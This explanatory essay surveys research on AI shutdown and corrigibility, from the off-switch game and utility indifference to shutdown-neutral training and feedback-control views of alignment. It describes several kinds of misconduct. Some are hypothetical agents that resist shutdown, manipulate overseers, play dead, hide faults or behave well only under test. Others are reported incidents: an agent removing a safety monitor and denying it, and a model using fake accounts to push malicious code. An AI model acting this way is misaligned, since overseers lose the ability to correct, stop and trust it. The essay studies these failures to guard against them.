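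If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², deferring to the human beats the robot's best alternative by σ²s − |μ|c. Here c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is how steeply, on average, the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value. The term |μ|c is what the robot would lose if the switch were operated without regard to the action's value. The term σ²s is what the human's judgement adds, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of the action's value.

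A designer could try to keep σ large by making the robot permanently unsure of itself. This makes the robot safer to interrupt but worse at its job. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and adding more doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose between.

The off-switch game changes the objective from a fixed quantity to whatever the human values, so the human still sets the goal without having to write it down. It also makes the switch part of the feedback loop, because the robot can infer from a press that its estimate of the action's value was too high. But in the model the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to find out whether the action is good, and decide for itself.

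### When the robot has the wrong formula

A robot can be uncertain about how to achieve its objective and still resist correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and who expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure what produces satisfaction, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It then resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because the drugs increase satisfaction as its formula defines it.

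*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this kind of failure. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the robot considers both equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54 and makes it look better than the safe action in both cases. When the human tells it to take the safe action, the faulty robot attributes the instruction to human error.

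One game in 20 has both a faulty robot and θ = 1, and ends with a score of −50. These games contribute −2.5 to the average score. No game can score more than 2, so the human's average is negative whatever instructions they give. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot ignores that command too.

If programmers instead build the robot so that it must stop when told, the human can ask for the safe action and press the switch if the robot starts on the risky one. Nine robots in ten earn 1 and the tenth earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if some route to the risky action avoids every place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes that route and the losses return.

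In Carey's other example, a safeguard fails to catch a robot's misunderstanding. The robot watches a human for a while and acts on its own only if it has predicted the human's choices accurately. Suppose it cannot distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad, and gives both the same label. It predicts the label correctly every time and passes the check. From then on it always performs the bad action, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

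These examples do not contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed wrong models as a subject for later work. Carey replies that a shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong. He wants a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can stop the system even if its reward function, beliefs or list of actions contain serious errors. The system should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. He concludes that such a system seems quite feasible within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so his paper is more a list of requirements for that approach than a rejection of it.

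Thorstad offers a broader defence of treating a shutdown request as evidence. He draws a comparison with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An AI system that receives an urgent request to stop should think it more likely that carrying on will lead to disaster, and if it cares about people's wishes, it may also object to disobedience in itself. Thorstad is concerned only with shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe, so he doesn't need the system to obey every time. He also points out that language models understand moral reasons far better than an agent with a short formula does. That makes an error as crude as a reversed sign less likely, but it doesn't help if a system already has such an error, which is the case Carey's button was meant for.

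### Paying the agent for what it loses

Programmers could instead give the agent one utility function for normal work and another for shutdown, and adjust the second so that the agent has nothing to gain or lose when someone presses the switch. This approach does not require the agent to learn anything from the switch.

The adjustment matters because, as Soares and colleagues prove, an unbalanced mixture gives the agent a reason either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. If continuing is worth 10 and shutting down 2, the agent will give up some value to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it will try to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it might do something alarming so that its programmers press it. Soares and colleagues also object to penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look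 for manipulation that the penalties don't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

Utility indifference adds 8 to the value of shutting down, so that shutting down and continuing are both worth 10. The LessWrong article *Utility indifference* credits the first version of the method to a technical report by Stuart Armstrong. The added amount has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and continuing is now worth 1,000, the amount must rise to 998. In general, for each action the agent might take first, the added amount equals the expected value of normal work if nobody presses the button, minus the expected value of shutdown if somebody does.

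With this compensating utility, the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it will not sacrifice any of its normal work to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues prove both results and then describe what goes wrong.

**The payment that removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown also removes its reason to prepare for it.** Suppose the agent is writing software for cranes on a building site. If the software stops the cranes on command, normal work is worth 9.9 and shutdown is worth 2. If the software ignores the command, normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth −1,000, because the cranes keep swinging. The payment makes shutdown worth as much as normal work, so it is 7.9 in the first case and 1,010 in the second. The agent therefore compares 9.9 with 10 and writes the dangerous software.

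**The agent can press the button to avoid bad news.** Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Normal work now continues only after heads, so its expected value when the button isn't pressed is 10. The payment for being shut down matches that value, so the agent also gets 10 after tails. The arm doubles the agent's expected score without changing the coin. An agent like this might also take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it loses.

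Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin-toss problem. They find the crane problem harder, because an agent that behaves exactly like a normal worker until the button is pressed will not use any resources to make itself easy to stop. Shutdown is also hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping immediately, but it could also keep itself running for days by insisting on taking the building down first.

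Utility indifference changes the agent's objective but not the loop. People can still stop the agent and change its goal, but pressing the off switch gives the agent no information about whether that goal was wrong. In the off-switch game, the robot waits in order to get that information.

### Would a set-point agent accept shutdown?

How an agent with set points behaves also depends on the value of being off. Suppose a planner tries to keep a room near 20 degrees, but an open window limits it to 18, and it has ten steps left to run. Its score at each step is −(x − 20)², where x is the room's temperature, so it scores −4 per step at 18 degrees. If its owner switches it off, the room drops to 10 degrees.

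| How the designer counts the score | Total if it stays on | Total if switched off | What the planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(x − 20)², and 0 at each step after shutdown | −40 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 100 − (x − 20)², and 0 at each step after shutdown | 960 | 0 | Staying on |
| −(x − 20)², before and after shutdown | −40 | −1,000 | Staying on |

Adding 100 points to the score at every step does not change which temperature is best, and if the machine always runs for ten steps, it does not change the machine's behavior at all. But if the machine can influence how long it runs, the extra points can change its best plan from stopping to continuing. Having a set point therefore does not determine whether an agent accepts shutdown. A simple thermostat accepts shutdown because it makes no plans.

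The first row agrees with an earlier result that Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) describe in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. An agent that gets zero reward at shutdown and negative reward everywhere else will shut down as soon as it can. They call this fairly safe but not very useful. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed making such an agent useful by giving it the goal of shutting down and letting it earn shutdown by doing useful tasks. An obvious danger is that the agent could behave alarmingly to get its button pressed.

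Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They prove that, for agents that come close to maximising a known reward, a small enough change adds less than one step to the guaranteed average time before the agent stops. But the guarantee can fail, however small the change, if the new environment contains a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but has a way out. The agent may enter that state and later leave, which they call playing dead.

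### An agent with no preference about when it stops

A small bonus is enough to end an agent's indifference between continuing and stopping. If both are worth exactly 10, a bonus of 0.01 for continuing gives the agent a reason to resist. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that *lacks* a preference, a condition that small bonuses are less likely to change. Someone who was indifferent between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician would choose law if the firm added £100 to the salary, while someone who lacked a preference would probably still be unable to choose.

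Thornley's agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers collecting two coins in a short run to collecting one, and collecting four coins in a long run to collecting three. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many coins it collects in each, and chooses between them at random.

The proposal gives up the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that an agent can compare any two prospects. Thornley had proved that, under some further conditions, agents with complete preferences will try to prevent shutdown whenever they prefer what they expect from staying on, and try to cause it whenever they prefer what they expect from stopping. Clark observes that his own argument doesn't cover an agent with the preferences Thornley proposes either, because no single number represents what the agent is trying to achieve. Of these proposals,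 this one departs furthest from the objective account.

In the real world an agent can rarely choose how long it runs. It can only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Suppose an agent will achieve 10 units of its goal in a short run and 100 in a long one, and there is a 90 per cent chance that its overseer will stop it early. The agent could give up 1 unit to persuade the overseer, cutting that chance to 10 per cent.

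| | Leave the overseer alone | Talk the overseer round |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved in a short run | 10 | 9 |
| Achieved in a long run | 100 | 99 |
| Chance of a short run | 90% | 10% |
| Expected value | 19 | 90 |
| Sum without the chances | 110 | 108 |

An agent that maximises expected value persuades the overseer not to shut it down. Thornley proves that, under some additional conditions, his agent chooses according to the last row. It adds up what it would achieve for each length of time it might run before shutdown, using weights it cannot influence, so it will not give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) compare this agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment.

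### Training an agent to be neutral

An agent can learn these preferences by playing the same small game many times, without remembering its earlier attempts, for a reward that depends on which run lengths it has already chosen. In one version, it has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. It can also press a button first, which gives it a third move and lets it reach a coin worth 4. Training divides the coin's value by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so both coins count as 1. It then multiplies the result by λ^(a − (i − 1)/k), where i is the number of the attempt, k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose this length, and λ is 0.9.

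On the third attempt, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 for choosing it again and about 1.11 for choosing the short one. Alternating would be best, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect the best coin available. The reward therefore trains an agent to have preferences that no reward could represent as its goal. This fits Alex Turner's view that reward shapes an agent, and that the agent need not be trying to get it.

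In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues first showed that the method works for very simple agents in a single game. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks that had to play games they had not seen in training. These agents chose between lengths fairly evenly. Depending on the training algorithm, they also collected 11 or 18 per cent more of the coins available at each length than agents with an ordinary reward, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the enforced randomness stopped the agents from memorising the training games.

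A later account of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on written descriptions of choices between short and long runs, then tested them on a new kind of choice, in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score overall but lowered the score for each run length.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
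|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models learned the training task almost perfectly, and some of the effect carried over to the new task. But the theory requires an agent that never gives something up to delay shutdown. If Qwen picked its answers at random with the probabilities in the table, there would be a 97 per cent chance of it doing so at least once in ten such choices. Llama also learned something broader than the researchers intended, since it avoided influencing its shutdown even when influencing it would have improved its score at every length. Both models only answered questions about points, and neither had a long task of its own to protect.

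Thorstad's main complaint is that the neutral agent can collect far fewer coins than an ordinary one. He imagines a game in which the long run offers many more coins than the short one. The neutral agent still chooses each half the time, so if the short run offers 2 coins and the long run 100, it averages 51, while an ordinary agent gets 100. It counts as perfectly "useful" only because the researchers measure usefulness separately for each run length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say they chose this measure because counting all the coins would reward agents for staying on.

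The complaint applies fully only when the agent can determine how long it runs. When every option leaves both lengths possible, a neutral agent doesn't choose at random, but it does give up the benefit of gaining more time, as the overseer example shows. People may be glad to lose that benefit when the agent would have gained the time by manipulating someone. They would be less glad if running out of power counted as shutdown, because a neutral agent would then not sacrifice anything to recharge its battery.

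A neutral agent will not give anything up to make an early shutdown more or less likely, so it won't do so to break the off switch or to repair a broken one. Its preferences also don't prevent it from building other agents that resist shutdown. The researchers admit this but make two points in reply. First, an agent that copies itself produces more neutral agents, while building a capable agent with different preferences would give it an alignment problem of its own. Second, it will not give anything up to hide what it is doing, so people should have a good chance of noticing. The second point is stronger because it follows from the theory and doesn't depend on how hard training is.

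Thornley's proposal leaves people in charge of the goal and gives the agent no preference about how long it runs. The agent allows people to correct it, but it does not learn from being stopped or help them find out what is wrong.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

An agent that helped people correct it would meet more of the original definition of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair its own safety measures, or at least report that they had broken, and to build only machines that people can also correct. They could not say how much of its normal work such a system should give up to do this. In the crane example, the agent with utility indifference gave up none.

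The AI researcher Max Harms proposed in 2024 to remove the competing goal by making corrigibility the agent's only goal. The agent would build a bridge or look for a cure because the people in charge of it had asked, and everything else it did would serve their ability to understand, correct and stop it. Harms also argues that training need not get this exactly right, because a nearly corrigible agent would help people find and remove its remaining faults.

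In the crane example, such an agent gives up the 0.1 and writes the software that obeys, because it has no normal work to protect from the loss. The proposal replaces the objective and gives the agent a reason to keep the loop working. It also lets the people in charge choose all the agent's goals, so the agent is only as safe as the goals they choose.

Soares and colleagues foresaw a problem with making shutdown the top priority. An agent that must preserve its ability to shut down above all else might use resources repeatedly checking that it still could. This is the problem of the 100 paperclips, in which a planner keeps adding locks to gain a little more certainty. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether corrigibility is a level to hold or a quantity to maximise. An agent that tried to maximise the total correction it received over the years would have a reason to stay switched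 on, and perhaps to make mistakes for people to correct, so the goal has to concern how the agent responds to people now.

Harms's hope that a near miss will correct itself also depends on the kind of miss. An agent that is slightly too slow to report its faults will still report them, and people can train it to be quicker. But suppose people praised an agent during training whenever it reported a fault, and it learned to seek their praise. As long as honest reports earn the most praise, it behaves like a corrigible agent. Once it finds a fault that would disappoint people and that they are unlikely to discover, it has a reason not to report it.

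## Correcting AI systems across successive versions

If an agent does not disclose a fault and helps build its successor, the fault may persist after the agent is replaced. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. The system to be controlled is then AI development, and the outer loop consists of the people who test each version, retrain it, and decide whether it may work on the next.

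In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (February 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that keeping an AI system aligned while it improves itself is a problem for control theory. He complains that much writing on AI safety assumes that nobody can correct the system during this process, or never considers the possibility. On that assumption, developers have to give the first system exactly the right values and hope that these survive every later change. Millidge agrees that this would almost certainly fail, but he thinks developers can correct the values along the way.

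### Reaching Mars without steering

Millidge imagines engineers who know nothing of feedback and try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Turbulence and small variations in thrust push it off course. If the route were a straight line of 200 million kilometres, an error of one degree would make the rocket miss by about 3.5 million kilometres, and hitting the planet would require an accuracy of about a thousandth of a degree. Since no calculation will get them there, the engineers could wrongly conclude that nobody can reach Mars. Real spacecraft get there by measuring how far they have strayed and firing their thrusters to correct their course.

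The same reasoning applies to a line of AI models. Suppose each version is too ready to act without asking, and this fault becomes 1.5 times as large each time it is passed on to the next version. A fault of 0.01 in the first version then exceeds 1 by the thirteenth. Making the initial fault ten times smaller only delays this until the nineteenth. But if developers measure the fault in each version and subtract 0.7 times that amount from the fault in the next, each version has 0.8 times the fault of the one before, so the fault shrinks whether it started at 0.01 or at 1.

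A commenter on Millidge's post thought he had misread the pessimists as claiming that small errors grow from version to version. According to the commenter, they think the first system already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only because it is too weak to gain by resisting, while later systems have equally wrong goals and more power. If so, the problem is that correction works on early versions but fails on later ones, which have an incentive to stop it.

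Millidge wants developers to start with a model that is already fairly well aligned and corrigible, and he thinks current models such as Claude may be good enough. The loop would then keep later versions close to that starting point. This partly answers the pessimists, but the loop then depends on the corrigibility it is supposed to preserve.

Rohin Shah's earlier comparison with a car driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles rests on the same reasoning. A programmer who could predict the weather, the friction of the road and the movements of every other car could in principle plan the whole drive in advance, even for a car without sensors. In practice, small errors would accumulate until the car crashed. Shah meant that an AI system needs some way to learn what people want in circumstances that nobody foresaw, not that somebody has to check it every few steps.

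Shah's reservation about the car also applies to the rocket. Millidge's engineers know where Mars is, but people do not fully know what they want from AI, so their feedback can be wrong even when it is prompt and honest. Shah concluded that people also have to look after how they work out what they want, and protect that process from manipulation. He was more hopeful about questions that are too hard for people to judge, because better AI tools could help people answer them.

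### The Model Spec as a set point

AI companies have begun to publish documents that serve as something like a set point. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it describes as its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

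The revised Spec addresses some of the problems that Shah raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about users who might change their minds on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out what the user may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions and its own, including those in the Spec.

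A new section requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report evidence that it is misaligned or that someone has compromised its oversight. Another addition forbids it from delegating work to get around a restriction, which would rule out using a helper to build a fortress around the 100 paperclips.

People can revise this set point, unlike a fixed objective. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance the company has struck. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

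A model's distance from the Spec is much harder to measure than a room's distance from 20 degrees. Suppose testers mark two versions out of 10 on each of the five values. One gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4, and the other gets 8 for everything. Their shortfalls both add up to 10, so on that measure they are equally far from perfect marks. If the testers square the shortfalls before adding them, the totals are 40 and 20, and the second version is much closer. The Spec gives no such formula, and its values often conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations would support anyway, so they are little help with the hard cases.

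Another commenter on Millidge's post turned this into a general objection, arguing that people have only a vague idea of the set point and no reliable way to tell how close a model is to it. If they could measure that distance, the commenter said, they could adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training changes) until the distance was zero, and would not need control theory.

Feedback can still work with a rough measure. In the example of the growing fault, the faults shrink as long as developers subtract between 0.5 and 2.5 times each version's fault from the next. If they aim for 1.5, they can overestimate or underestimate every fault by half and still succeed. They fail if the test reads zero when the fault is large, or if it gets the direction wrong. So Millidge needs tests that detect every important kind of fault, but not an exact measure of distance from the target.

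### Tests that may miss the fault

There was a dispute in the autumn of 2026 over how well current tests detect misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that undetected, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. Its confidence therefore depends heavily on having looked for the problem and not found it.

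In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

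A calculation shows why the last criticism matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and the tests then find nothing. If the tests would catch such a fault 95 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. If they would catch it only half the time, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 5 per cent.

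A test can also be too easy to measure the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Relying partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

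People may also disagree about when a measurement should trigger a warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Outsiders can check this only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

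### Whether retraining moves a model the right way

Once a test finds a fault, developers need a way to correct it. Millidge lists several, including further training, editing what a model has learned, and changing its internal activity while it runs. He asks that these methods at least have their intended effect, so that turning up a dial marked "go left" makes the system go left, but he does not ask for a full understanding of how they work.

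Retraining does not always meet even this modest standard. The experiments on Claude models showed that one kind of training can improve behaviour broadly, while another improves it little beyond tests that resemble the training. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec and is trying new training methods. A week before it published the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

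An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how hard it can be to tell whether retraining has worked. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

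Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising a test.

Both explanations can account for the same measured rate of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves at rate m in real use, recognises a test with probability t, and always behaves well when it recognises one, its measured rate is m(1 − t).

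| | Real rate m | Chance of recognising a test t | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| New model, better behaved | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| New model, better at spotting tests | 20% | 75% | 5% |

In the last row, the correction has changed the sensor without fixing the fault. This is worse than a constant error, such as a thermometer that always reads two degrees low, because the error grows as developers train the model to do well on the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

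Under the revised Model Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. A model that followed this rule would behave the same way in tests and in real use, so it would not matter whether it recognised a test. But developers still have to check whether a model follows the rule, and one that recognises their tests can appear to follow it by complying only during them.

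In response to such problems, Millidge argues that developers can see far more of an AI system than engineers can see of most physical systems, because they have its code, its weights and a record of its internal activity. He concedes that using this access will probably require large advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. He also expects a model that is still mostly aligned to want to stay that way, and so not to work against the measurements. That seems reasonable for small faults in a model that cares about correcting them, but it offers no protection against a model whose fault is that it wants to pass the developers' tests.

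### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Developers also have to make corrections in time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the increase is probably due to AI doing AI research.

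Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which makes AI more capable. This loop amplifies changes, whereas a thermostat's counteracts them. If each round produces 0.9 times as much progress as the last, total progress levels off at ten times that of the first round, but if each produces 1.1 times as much, progress keeps accelerating. Davidson thinks METR's findings make acceleration more likely, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent it.

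Millidge suggests pausing after each round of self-improvement for as long as the tests and corrections take. Unlike an engineer controlling a falling rocket, a developer can pause by leaving the model switched off. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan for legislation includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

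The length of this wait can be judged against the speed of AI progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, this length doubles about every 110 days, so the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly half to four fifths of one doubling. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. At that pace, 27 hours would rise to 39 in 60 days and to 48 in 90.

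These figures compare two speeds, but they do not prove that the loop is stable. Task length measures what models can do, not how far their values have moved, and the wait might slow the trend. Stability depends on how much of a fault each version passes on to the next, how strongly developers correct it, and how old their information is when they do.

The earlier example can show the effect of old information. Each version again passes on 1.5 times its fault, and developers subtract 0.7 times the latest fault they have measured. A negative number means the model has become too timid.

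| Version | No correction | Current reading | Reading one version old | Reading two versions old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 25.63 | 0.17 | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 129.75 | 0.07 | −0.08 | −5.99 |

When the readings are two versions old, the faults swing ever more widely, and changing the strength of the correction does not help. Developers have to subtract more than 0.5 times the measured fault to outpace its growth, but with this delay, any correction that large makes the swings grow. If the readings are d versions old, a correction proportional to the measured fault can work only if each version passes on less than 1 + 1/d times its own fault, which is 2 times for a delay of one version and 1.5 times for a delay of two. Wiener's factory owner could always make smaller corrections because his surplus did not grow by itself,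 but developers cannot if their models' faults multiply.

On this reasoning, a wait is useful if it lets developers finish testing and correcting a model before it works on its successor. Two recent investigations suggest that 60 days may be too short. Anthropic published its analysis of the AISI incident 80 days after AISI's own report. METR's review of the early warning threshold appeared 113 days after the date it assessed, and by then task length had doubled on METR's trend. These figures probably exaggerate the delay, because companies usually know their results before they publish them. But the wait would also have to leave time to retrain the model and test it again.

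Developers could tolerate longer delays if they tracked corrections that had not yet taken effect and predicted the result. To predict it, they would need to know how faults pass from one version to the next. A commenter on Millidge's post objected that nobody knows this "physics" of self-improvement, and that without it, control theory is at best a framework. Another pointed out that control theory often assumes quantities that change smoothly, whereas a model's behaviour may change suddenly when its capabilities cross some threshold. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its report. Smaller steps between versions, with tests after each, would reduce this danger but could not rule out a sudden change within one step.

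### Simple controllers and complex systems

Millidge expects that fairly simple AI systems will have to control much more capable ones. He is optimistic about this because controllers are often simpler than what they control. A thermostat holds a room's temperature without calculating how the air moves, and hunger regulates how much very complex animals eat, though imperfectly.

Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to count against the error-correction account, since it says that a regulator with too few responses must fail. Suppose a new version can be too obedient or too stubborn, and also too secretive or too talkative. Developers who can only make models more or less obedient have two responses to these four combinations. They can correct the obedience, but some versions will still be too secretive and others too talkative.

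But the law applies only to differences that affect what the regulator is trying to hold steady. A thermostat does not need to track the positions of individual air molecules because temperature summarises what matters about them. Millidge also requires a variety of sensors and methods of correction that together cover most of the independent ways a model's values can change. His controller can therefore use a simple calculation, but it must be able to make many kinds of correction.

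The disagreement is about how many independent ways a model can go wrong. If most misbehaviour has a few common causes, a few kinds of training may correct most of it. If every new situation produces different faults, the controller has to be nearly as complex as the model. The evidence is mixed, since some alignment training has carried over to very different situations and much of it has not.

Developers could also increase the controller's variety by including AI systems in it. One commenter on Millidge's post estimated that more than 80 per cent of feedback control in this setting would consist of human oversight and AI researchers helping to align the next AI researcher. Such a controller could respond to far more situations than people could, but it may share the faults of the model it corrects. For example, if the model and its AI supervisor are both too secretive, neither will report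 the problem.

### What *Out of Control* asks of control theory

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants researchers to replace such general arguments with formal ones. Perrier objects that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which guarantee nothing about other models. It is also often unclear how one safety measure affects another. For example, badly chosen training data can undermine a good filter on a model's outputs.

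Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers. The lowest four run from physical hardware to the model's architecture, where engineers already have well-understood controls. The next three cover training, behaviour and internal workings, and the top three cover people's preferences, interactions between AI systems, and society. For each layer, Perrier wants researchers to state what can vary, what they can measure, what they can change, and what the layer guarantees to the one above. A safety filter, for instance, could then rely on known limits to how far training will change the model.

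A small mathematical model illustrates how two layers could work together. The list of numbers w represents an AI system's parameters. At each step, training subtracts a correction u and random noise ξ disturbs the result, so w becomes w − u + ξ. A behavioural test gives a score y = c·w + v, where c contains each parameter's weight in the score and v is the noise in the test. The controller should keep the score near a target without making large corrections.

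Control theory has a standard solution to this problem. For a single parameter with a target of zero, if corrections and errors of the same size carry equal penalties, the best controller removes about 62 per cent of the estimated error at each step. If training and the test are equally noisy, the best estimate also moves about 62 per cent of the way from the predicted score to the measured one. By a theorem called the separation principle, engineers can design the controller and the estimator separately and still get the best possible combination. The result is the thermostat from the beginning of the report, with an optimal gain and a way of allowing for a noisy thermometer.

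Perrier anticipates the objection that real AI systems are too complicated for control theory, and replies that the field has methods for systems that people understand only roughly. Even an approximate model, Perrier argues, can give useful limits on what may go wrong. Another objection is that systems will exploit a badly specified goal. Perrier answers that this problem affects every kind of optimisation, and that some control methods are designed for the worst case.

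Planning for the worst case still requires someone to say which cases are possible. An engineer can guarantee that a bridge will withstand winds up to a stated speed, but nobody has a comparable limit for how much a model's values might change when it helps design its successor. Perrier leaves this work to future research, which should produce faithful, manageable models of AI agents and connect the theory to large frontier systems. *Out of Control* contains no experiments on language models or proofs about them.

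Perrier's formulas can fail even for the small mathematical model once it has more than one parameter. Suppose there are two, and the test score is their sum. Parameters of 1 and −1 give a score of 0, and so do 5 and −5. The controller can keep the sum near its target, but the score does not measure the difference between the parameters, and training noise gradually pushes that difference further from its starting value. The best estimate of the parameters gets less accurate at every step, so the steady solution that the formulas assume does not exist. Repeating the test does not help, so the developers need a second test that measures something else.
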